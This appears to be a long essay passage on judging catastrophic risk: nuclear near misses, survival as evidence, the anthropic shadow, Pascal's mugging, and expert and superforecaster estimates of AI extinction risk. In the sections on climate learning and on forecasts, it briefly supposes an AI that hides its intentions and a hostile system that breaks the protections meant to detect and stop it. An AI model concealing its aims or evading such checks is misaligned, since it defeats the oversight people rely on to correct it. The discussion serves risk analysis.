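Survival so far has proved some warnings wrong. In his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said that unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within "at the most, ten years". He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

Mueller lists Snow's prediction among the failed predictions of the nuclear age without mentioning its conditions. Snow was assuming that there would be no agreement on nuclear tests, that the arms race between America and the Soviet Union would accelerate, and that other countries would join in. In 1963 the two powers and Britain agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, so he could have said that his conditions were never met. But the arms race went on, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Apart from tests,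 no nuclear bomb went off in that decade, by accident or on purpose, and none has since.

If Snow's certainty meant 99 percent, the next ten years were strong evidence against his estimate. Someone who in 1960 gave equal weight to his estimate and to a rival estimate of 10 percent should by 1970 have favoured the rival by 90 to 1. Snow's conditions weaken this result a little, since a listener could attribute some of the forecast's failure to the treaty.

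Snow also made a weaker claim, that if enough states make enough bombs, some will eventually go off through "accident, or folly, or madness". Survival so far hasn't refuted this. A gamble repeated at a constant risk eventually goes wrong, but at a risk of 0.1 percent a year that could easily take a thousand years.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. John F. Kennedy said in 1960 that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the next presidential election, but only five had tested one by then. The international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Their records are a reason to distrust confident forecasts with dates. They are much weaker evidence against someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 percent a year, because that person also expected Snow and Morgenthau to be wrong.

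### Near misses

Counting peaceful years treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as an uneventful year. Hellman compares the record to a coin of unknown bias that has come up tails 66 times in a row. We learn more from the tosses if somebody noticed that the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before it fell.

Hellman takes the space shuttle as his example. Before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA managers were reassured by an unbroken run of successful launches, 23 by his count (there had been 24). Even 24 successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 12 percent per launch. The managers also had evidence that hot gas had partly burned through the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets on some earlier flights, more often in cold weather. The morning of Challenger's last launch was unusually cold, and the engineers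 who had designed the booster tried to delay it.

Nuclear weapons have also had near misses. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to using it.

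In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that America had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a war with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to consider whether Russia was under attack.

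In the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued against Mueller that such incidents show the world has been playing Russian roulette.

### Fragile or well protected?

Mueller sees the same incidents as evidence that the protection works. He debated this with the science journalist John Horgan in Scientific American's *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons*. Mueller said that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were determined to avoid a war, so the number of weapons in Cuba made no difference. Horgan replied that the world had avoided nuclear war more through luck than through rationality, and that Soviet forces in Cuba could have struck without Khrushchev's permission. Mueller responded by asking whether it was also luck that no American president had killed himself by self-flagellation in a couple of hundred years.

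Mueller's joke doesn't address Horgan's point about permission. A leader determined to avoid war is unlikely to order one, but he may not be able to stop a submarine captain who can't reach Moscow by radio and thinks war may have started. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists incomplete information and improper action by subordinates among the ways the Cuban crisis could have escalated.

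To judge whether a near miss shows fragility, it helps to ask whether whatever stopped the disaster was designed to stop it. When sprinklers put out a fire, the building's owner learns that they work. But the space shuttle's designers never meant its O-rings to burn at all, so a ring that burned a third of the way through was a sign that the design had failed, even though the shuttle came home. NASA's managers treated the unburned part of the ring as a safety margin.

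The nuclear incidents include both working safeguards and luck. In 1995 the warning reached the president, he waited, and the rocket fell into the sea, so the system of consultation did roughly what its designers intended. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was closer to luck, because he was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and had to travel on one of them. Petrov's case falls in between. The Soviet command had put a person in the chain to exercise judgment, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had passed it on, but a different officer might have trusted the computer.

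Survival also limits how dangerous the incidents can have been. Suppose there have been thirty serious near misses since 1945. If each had an even chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all was about one in a billion, so they can't all have been that dangerous. If each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of surviving them all was 55 percent. People who cite near misses as evidence of luck should therefore lower their estimate of the danger in each one as the list grows. Yet thirty incidents at 2 percent each still amount to a substantial hazard of about 0.7 percent a year.

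A single crisis may also account for much of the danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If it was one in three, and the chance of nuclear war in each of the remaining years was only 0.2 percent, the chance of reaching 2026 without nuclear war was still 57 percent. In that case, we can learn little from an 81-year average about how dangerous the next crisis would be.

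### Estimates of the hazard

Hellman (2012) tried to make up for the lack of nuclear wars to study by breaking one down into smaller failures that have happened. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* sets out four steps for a war that begins with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis: an event occurs that could start a crisis, it does start one, the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and this grows into a full-scale war.

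Hellman used the history of the Cold War to estimate the probability of the first step at 6 percent a year and the second at one in three. The last two steps have never happened, so he used a range of 10 to 50 percent for each. Multiplying the probabilities gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but most of the range comes from the two steps he had no data for. It also leaves out wars that start in other ways, so Hellman treats the result as a lower bound.

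In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to estimate the danger of several routes to nuclear war. He put the expected probability of nuclear war over the period he studied above 50 percent. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online comparison of such estimates, converts his result to 1.4 percent a year. It also lists a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues with a range of 0.0001 to 7 percent a year. Survival so far makes the top of that range less plausible, because at a constant 7 percent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been only about 0.3 percent.

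*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts. The researchers asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the specialists and 1 percent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. The typical specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

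Williams and colleagues also collect the results of earlier surveys. The table below lists some of these estimates and, for each, the chance of going 81 years without the event if the yearly risk had been constant. The yearly figures for 2024 are based on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over about twenty years.

| Estimate | Event | Annual hazard | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
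| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% | 58% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% | 16% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 67–98% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war | 1.4% | 32% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 81% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

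The estimates are for different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A single bomb in a city would count as an attack but might kill far fewer than 10 million people. Survival so far isn't enough to rule out any of the estimates in the table. Even if the highest were correct, the chance of going 81 years without an attack would be about one in six.

The estimates from the two groups surveyed in 2024 differ by a factor of five. It would take about 1,100 more years without anyone using a nuclear weapon for the evidence to favour the superforecasters' lower estimate by 10 to 1. Superforecasters have beaten specialists in forecasting tournaments, which is some reason to trust them more. But those tournaments were mostly about events that happen fairly often and within a year or so, and nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars.

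A year or two without nuclear war reveals little about how likely one was, as forecasts made after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 show. Forecasters in one project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year at 0.35 percent and thought an accident or false alarm the most likely cause. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which considers war as a possible cause of delay to advanced AI, reports that estimates of an imminent nuclear war in autumn 2022 ranged from 1.6 percent to the physicist Max Tegmark's 17 percent. No nuclear war followed, but someone who had thought these two estimates equally good would then have favoured the lower one by only about 1.2 to 1.

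In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the nuclear danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from a little over 1 percent a year to about 17 percent. At 17 percent, the chance of surviving the next four years was 48 percent. Our survival is therefore evidence against his wartime figure, but it only halves the odds of that figure relative to the peacetime one.

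The specialists in the 2024 survey also considered six safeguards, including a secure communications network for leaders and reviews of how each country could prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. They thought that adopting all six would halve the risk. If they are right, governments could still make the weapons much safer, which suggests that existing protections have not solved the problem.

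### The anthropic shadow

All this arithmetic assumes that survival is ordinary evidence. Some people object that we could never have observed anything else, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Perhaps, then, we can learn nothing from a clean record about how likely such catastrophes are.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) turns this worry into a formula. The paper mainly covers natural dangers such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions. It argues that these have been more common, or at least more probable, than the geological record suggests, because nobody would have survived the worst ones to study the record. The *anthropic shadow* is its name for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

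Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, which humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. On 100 planets like ours, fifty would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. People would also be alive on the fifty planets that had no eruption. So only five of the 55 inhabited planets would have signs of an eruption in their rocks, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

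If P is the true probability of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the survivors see the catastrophe in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by this gives the factor by which the true probability exceeds the one that survivors see:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the factor is 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

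They don't apply the formula to nuclear war, and note that we can seldom learn much about human-made dangers from deep history. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, goes further and lists nuclear war among the catastrophes that the shadow may have led us to underestimate. He also suggests that we may be living in a world where some disasters are long overdue, like a balloon so full that the smallest pin would burst it. If he were right, 81 years without a nuclear war would give us no reason to think the risk is low.

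### Jack and Jill

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the bias doesn't exist. He grants that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, but says our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have. It doesn't matter in itself, he argues, that we couldn't easily have had different evidence.

He imagines Jack, who lives on an earth with dangerous volcanoes, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her. Both study the earth's history and find few eruptions and no fatal ones. Jill could have found a dead planet, so she can obviously treat Jack's survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. Jack has the same information about the earth, and all he knows beyond that is that he is Jack, which isn't evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

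The figure of 5.5 correctly gives the number of eruptions survivors will probably find if the true rate is already known. Jack has to infer the true rate from his planet's survival and the eruptions he finds. Survival suggests that eruptions are rare. The eruptions in the rocks then suggest that they are more common than he would otherwise have thought. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the rate Jack sees is about the right one to believe.

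Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods and wants to know whether the true chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Each eruption has a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. If the true chance were 1 in 2, life would almost never last 22 periods, so survival alone favours 1 in 11 by about 79,000 to 1. Among planets that do survive, however, finding two eruptions is 15 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2 than if it is 1 in 11. Together, these favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the factor of 15 and neglect the factor of 79,000.

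Thomas also considers the comparison that makes the shadow seem plausible. A woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide will catch only big fish, so she can't learn from her catch whether the pond has small ones. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's existence is likewise evidence that deadly eruptions are infrequent, because a planet where they were frequent would probably not have produced him.

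Thomas's argument is open to dispute because it relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how this works when the number of people who exist depends on the outcome. Two years earlier, Turchin had defended the anthropic shadow against several other objections. But if we reject Thomas's conclusion, it is hard to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree about a volcano when they have studied the same rocks.

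### A war with survivors

Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would hardly affect estimates of how likely nuclear war is, because such a war would probably leave many people alive. The Johns Hopkins report *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* accepts that nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but says that calling it an existential risk is careless. For a war with an even chance of happening, the formula gives a factor of only 1.03 if humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving it, and only 1.5 if the chance of survival were 50 percent.

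Smaller wars fit the idea even less well because they leave witnesses. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have described in great detail what happened to them. The event in the 2024 survey, a disaster that kills at least 10 million people, would leave billions of people alive. If such disasters were likely, we would expect history books to record one.

The calculations for 81 years need little or no correction for the shadow, even if someone defends it by counting people instead of planets. If a nuclear war with an even chance of happening killed 90 percent of humanity, only 1 in 11 of the people alive afterwards, across all the possible worlds, would have such a war in their past, which gives the factor of 5.5 again. But Jill would still see a peaceful planet and conclude that wars there were probably rare, and the people on it would have the same reason to think so. Pessimists therefore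 can't use the shadow to cancel the evidence that survival provides.

### Years that don't count

A year without a catastrophe is evidence about its risk only if the catastrophe could have happened that year. Counting all 81 years since 1945 is generous, because America was the only country with the bomb until 1949, and the two superpowers took longer to build enough weapons and missiles to kill hundreds of millions of people. If the count starts in 1960, a 1 percent annual risk would have left a 52 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a catastrophe, instead of 44 percent, so the shorter record is weaker evidence of safety.

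Some dangers have a much longer record. The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider could cite the moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of violent collisions caused by cosmic rays. But they also had to assume that these natural collisions were like the ones in the machine. Kent reports that their upper limit on the risk over ten years ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

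Humanity has probably not yet spent a single year exposed to an AI able to kill everyone. Researchers named the field in 1956, but as far as anyone knows, none of the chess programs, spam filters, chatbots or other systems built in the seventy years since could have done it. Humanity would have survived those systems whether the risk from a superhuman AI were 0.1 percent a year or 10 percent, so its survival should not change the relative odds of the two figures. Similarly, a patient's safe use of small doses of a drug is little evidence that a much larger dose is safe.

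The years with weaker AI provide some indirect evidence. They show how often systems behave in ways their builders didn't intend, and whether companies find the faults before or after release. If these faults become rarer as systems become more capable, there is reason for some optimism about the next system, but if they become more common or harder to detect, there is reason for worry. Someone has to examine the faults to tell which is happening, because the number of years without a catastrophe would be the same in both cases.

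## How much weight a disputed probability deserves

We can't determine the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe from the record of past warnings or from our survival so far, so anyone making decisions about AI has to use an estimate that informed people dispute. Some people treat a danger that nobody can measure as if its probability were zero, while others would block a technology over any disaster they can imagine, however unlikely.

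### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future. Within days, Alexander accused him of what he called the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship 100 miles long heading for earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would conclude that it was harmless.

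Cowen can reply that calling every scenario unlikely doesn't promise a good outcome. But his argument requires extinction to be much less likely than the worried researchers think, and not knowing what will happen doesn't show that it is.

Alexander can't justify a high probability by appealing to ignorance either. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should start at 50 percent. But that figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone who lists extinction and survival gets 50 percent for extinction, while someone who lists extinction, stagnation, steady progress and utopia gets 25 percent without knowing anything more about AI.

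Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, and that the number makes a wild claim sound scientific. She is right about the data, since there are no past extinctions by AI to count, but no data support a figure of zero either.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger stops a man in the street and demands $10. The stranger has no weapon, but he says he will use magical powers to kill a million people in another world if the man refuses. The man puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. The expected loss from refusing is then a millionth of a life, so he keeps his money. The stranger raises the threat to a quadrillion people. If the man still puts the chance at one in a trillion, the expected loss is now 1,000 lives, and he should pay.

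Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it in which Pascal himself hands over his wallet. The mugging is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies harms by probabilities, because the mugger can easily add zeros to the threat. A critic who says a new drug has some tiny chance of killing everyone on earth is using the same trick.

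The best reply is that the man should have lowered his estimate of one in a trillion when the mugger raised the number of lives, because power over a quadrillion lives is harder to believe in than power over a million. Robin Hanson has suggested a reason. If a quadrillion people exist, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the chance of meeting one of those few should shrink as the number of victims grows. If each extra zero makes the threat ten times less likely, the expected loss stays at a millionth of a life however many lives the mugger claims to threaten. The man also has no more reason to think that paying will save those people than that it will kill them.

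This reply works against the mugger because he offers no evidence except his word, but it doesn't work against someone who has a reason for the large number. An asteroid big enough to kill 1.5 billion people isn't less likely to exist because it would kill so many, and astronomers can look for it.

### Is any probability too small to count?

Another way to stop the mugger is to ignore every probability below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk he thought such men ignored in practice. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion as his own threshold.

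Ignoring dangers with very small estimated probabilities saves people from using their limited time to investigate every wild story. Such small estimates also mean little, since hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-trillion danger from a one-in-a-quadrillion danger by thinking about it.

But a threshold gives bad results when small risks add up. An eight-mile drive in America carries roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of death, so a driver following Buffon's rule wouldn't bother with a seat belt. Someone who makes two such drives a day for fifty years runs a total risk of about 1 in 270. People can bring any risk below the threshold by dividing it into short enough periods. A threshold is therefore defensible only if it applies to a policy's total risk over its whole life.

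A second problem is that a threshold makes a tiny change in probability decisive. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living another day is about 1 in 5 sextillion. To avoid this, she has to refuse some trade along the way, even though it would greatly increase the prize and barely lower her chance of getting it. A threshold determines which trade she refuses, but that trade is no worse than the one before it.

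So every available rule has some unattractive result. In practice the problem is small if we count only people alive today. With 8 billion lives at stake, a risk of extinction below 1 in 8 billion means less than one expected death. Ordinary weighing already makes that negligible in any large decision, so nobody needs a special rule to exclude it. The problem becomes serious when we also count trillions of future people, because tiny probabilities can then outweigh every other consideration.

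The warnings about AI still deserve some weight. Alexander's lowest published estimate is one in five, and even people who think he exaggerates usually give figures far above one in a million. Pascal's mugging better fits the case of a single donor who hopes $100 will prevent extinction, because the money might lower the risk by only one part in a trillion.

### Losses without limit

The mugger invents his enormous numbers. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that a real danger can have a similar effect.

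Suppose disasters come in sizes of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each size is twenty times less likely than the one before. Each size then adds half as much to the expected loss as the previous one, and the total is only twice what the smallest size contributes. If each size is only ten times less likely, they all contribute the same amount, and the expected loss is infinite because the list of sizes never ends.

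Weitzman argued that when people have little data, the chance of extreme loss may well fall slowly as the loss gets larger. If a quantity follows a bell curve and someone knows its average and standard deviation exactly, the chance of a result six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. But if they had to estimate both from five observations, they should put the chance of a result that far out at about 1 in 370, because the true variation may be much larger than those five suggest. Applying this to climate change, Weitzman guessed that if greenhouse gases doubled and slow effects such as thawing permafrost added to the warming, there was a 5 percent chance that temperatures would rise by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance that they would rise by more than 20°C.

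His result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, also requires that harm grow without limit as people lose everything. Many economists use formulas for well-being with this property. In Jones's model with γ at 2, for instance, each tenfold fall in consumption makes life about ten times worse, so well-being can fall without limit.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that these conditions seldom hold together. A formula with no floor implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of losing all its consumption. Nordhaus gave the example of a killer asteroid, which people clearly wouldn't pay an enormous sum to deflect if the chance of impact were one in a trillion trillion. He also pointed out that society can learn and change course. When he ran his own climate model with extreme settings, he got a catastrophe only by combining very high warming, very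 severe damage and a failure of policy.

Nordhaus is right that the expected loss isn't infinite, because humanity has a finite amount to lose. Weitzman accepted that some ceiling was needed, though he warned that the answer would then depend heavily on where people put it. A weaker form of Weitzman's point still holds. Suppose disasters come in eight sizes, from 800 deaths to 8 billion, each ten times larger and ten times less likely than the one before. Each size then contributes an eighth of the expected deaths. No recorded disaster has killed 800 million people, so even a perfect record of past disasters would leave out the two largest sizes, which account for a quarter of the expected deaths.

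How well Nordhaus's argument about learning holds depends on the technology. The climate warms over decades, which leaves time to react, but an AI that hid its intentions might not leave any.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Engineers and scientists sometimes report extremely small risks, such as one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is correct. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the chance of disaster is the sum of the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

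P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The case in which the report is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case in which it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is almost exactly one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

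A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't especially pessimistic. Scientists retract some papers, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was at most a few hundred million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His arithmetic was fine, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the earth's interior only by conduction.

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, he and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained why they thought this would not happen. At any temperature a bomb could produce, the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. In the least favourable case the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of only 1.6, and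 they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

If that argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would have meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the first test carried a risk of one in a million, or 2,300 expected deaths. That is below Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million. But American weapons scientists did get a later calculation badly wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with a force of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

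The physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider, which first ran near Geneva in 2008, did better because they had more than one argument. Some people feared that the collider would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the earth. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, any such holes would evaporate at once. Cosmic rays striking the earth have also already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times. Critics replied that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while a collider might make slow ones that stayed inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see many very old stars of these kinds, which suggests that any black holes they stopped did not destroy them.

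If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is one in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same mistake, the risk rises to about one in 10 million. A second argument is therefore most useful when it comes from a different branch of science.

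The formula doesn't give the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A physicist could object that 1 in 1,000 is absurdly high for a collider, because an error in a proof of safety is no evidence of danger. If the figure were one in a trillion, the reported risk of one in a billion would still be about right. Such a low figure is harder to defend for AI. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause extinction, but would put the risk at 10 percent if the argument failed. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.5 percent, or 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

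The same arithmetic reduces very high estimates. If catastrophe is 90 percent likely when an argument for doom is sound and 1 percent likely otherwise, and the argument has only a 20 percent chance of being sound, the total risk is about 19 percent. People who are nearly certain that AI will or won't cause catastrophe often report what follows from their argument and leave out the chance that it is wrong.

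### Forecasters who stayed apart

People can still disagree widely about a risk after months of debating it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, tested whether exchanging arguments would bring estimates closer together. It paid 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters to make predictions, debate them in teams and try to persuade each other over several months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent.

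A second project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer. The best one they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent, so much of their dispute was about this century.

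Shorter-term forecasts haven't shown whether the superforecasters or the experts are more reliable. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. By itself, this result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, though both groups were badly wrong. Across all the questions with known answers, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who had forecast well were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

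In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with Pinker by asking where such precise-sounding estimates come from. People often multiply their guesses about several steps, which helps explain why their estimates differ so much. For AI to kill everyone, four protections might all have to fail: technical limits on AI's power, a ban on building it, goals that leave it harmless, and our ability to detect and stop a hostile system. Someone who gives each a 67 percent chance of failing gets a total of 20 percent, while someone who gives each 19 percent gets 0.13 percent. Their guesses differ by a factor of 3.5 at each step, and their totals differ by a factor of about 150.

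These figures assume that the failures are independent, which they probably aren't. An AI powerful enough to break through one protection is more likely to break through another, and that raises the total.

The tournaments therefore don't establish the true risk, but they do show that the sceptics' estimates are above zero. At 0.38 percent, the expected toll is about 30 million deaths. That far outweighs the benefit of a technology that would save 1 million lives, but not of one that would save 100 million.

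Tetlock is now involved in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which has AI systems make the forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent. The project also forecasts much smaller losses, such as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. These forecasts are useful because people can see whether the losses happen, and a forecaster who keeps underestimating small AI disasters has probably underestimated large ones too.

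Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones. Extinction is about as unusual as a question can be. Also, an AI forecaster that has learned from what people write about AI risk can't give a fully independent estimate of that risk.

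Harford doubts that we should want a single number. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would not have known that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government given only a 10 percent estimate of extinction risk would not know what to guard against.

### "Nontrivial" probabilities

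The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how people who worry about extinction often argue. They admit that a striking claim is unlikely, give it a probability of "just" 1 percent, and multiply by stakes so large that 1 percent is enough to support their conclusion. His main example is the claim that humanity's risk of extinction is high now but will become very low, and stay low for a very long time, if we survive the next few centuries. Unless that is true, preventing extinction today saves far fewer future lives, because a later disaster would probably wipe us out anyway. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs a long argument before it deserves a probability of 1 percent.

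A 1 percent probability is a stronger claim than it sounds. At most 100 incompatible futures can each have a 1 percent chance, and people can imagine thousands, so most of those must be less likely than that. In one parody, there is a nontrivial probability of a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to carols.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that Thorstad is wrong to treat the claim as unimportant because it is unproven. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that preventing extinction is worth 1 unit and a 1 percent chance that it is worth 1 million. The expected value is about 10,001 units, and 10,000 of them come from the unlikely case. Showing that a view is probably false therefore isn't enough to dismiss it when the stakes are high. People insure their houses for the same reason, though a fire is unlikely on any given day. Chappell also objects to Thorstad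 treating his own sense of what is implausible as the default that others must argue against.

Chappell's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on the 1 percent. If the unlikely case has a one-in-a-billion chance, it adds only a thousandth of a unit. Critics of his approach say that people choose 1 percent because it feels cautious and don't reduce it as the stakes rise, which is the mistake Pascal makes with the mugger. His defenders can answer that a long safe future is much more believable than the carols, because people want to avoid disasters and will keep trying to. That is a real reason, but it is imprecise enough that a reader could fairly take it to support 1 percent or 20 percent.

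The dispute about extinction by AI this century is easier, because it doesn't depend on what happens over millions of years. Sceptics have to explain why the chance is negligible when so many specialists and skilled forecasters think otherwise. Those specialists and forecasters may have made up their numbers too, but it would be odd to call their view too far-fetched to discuss.

### Pinker and Alexander

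On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later, saying that debates before a voting audience reward clever put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He thought bets on verifiable predictions were more useful.

Nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of human extinction, but people can check predictions about what AI will be able to do. In his reply of October 6, Alexander listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when, on his account, Pinker had doubted that AI would become much more capable. At the time of the 2022 exchange, language models couldn't reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to fix this, but Pinker didn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes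 problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

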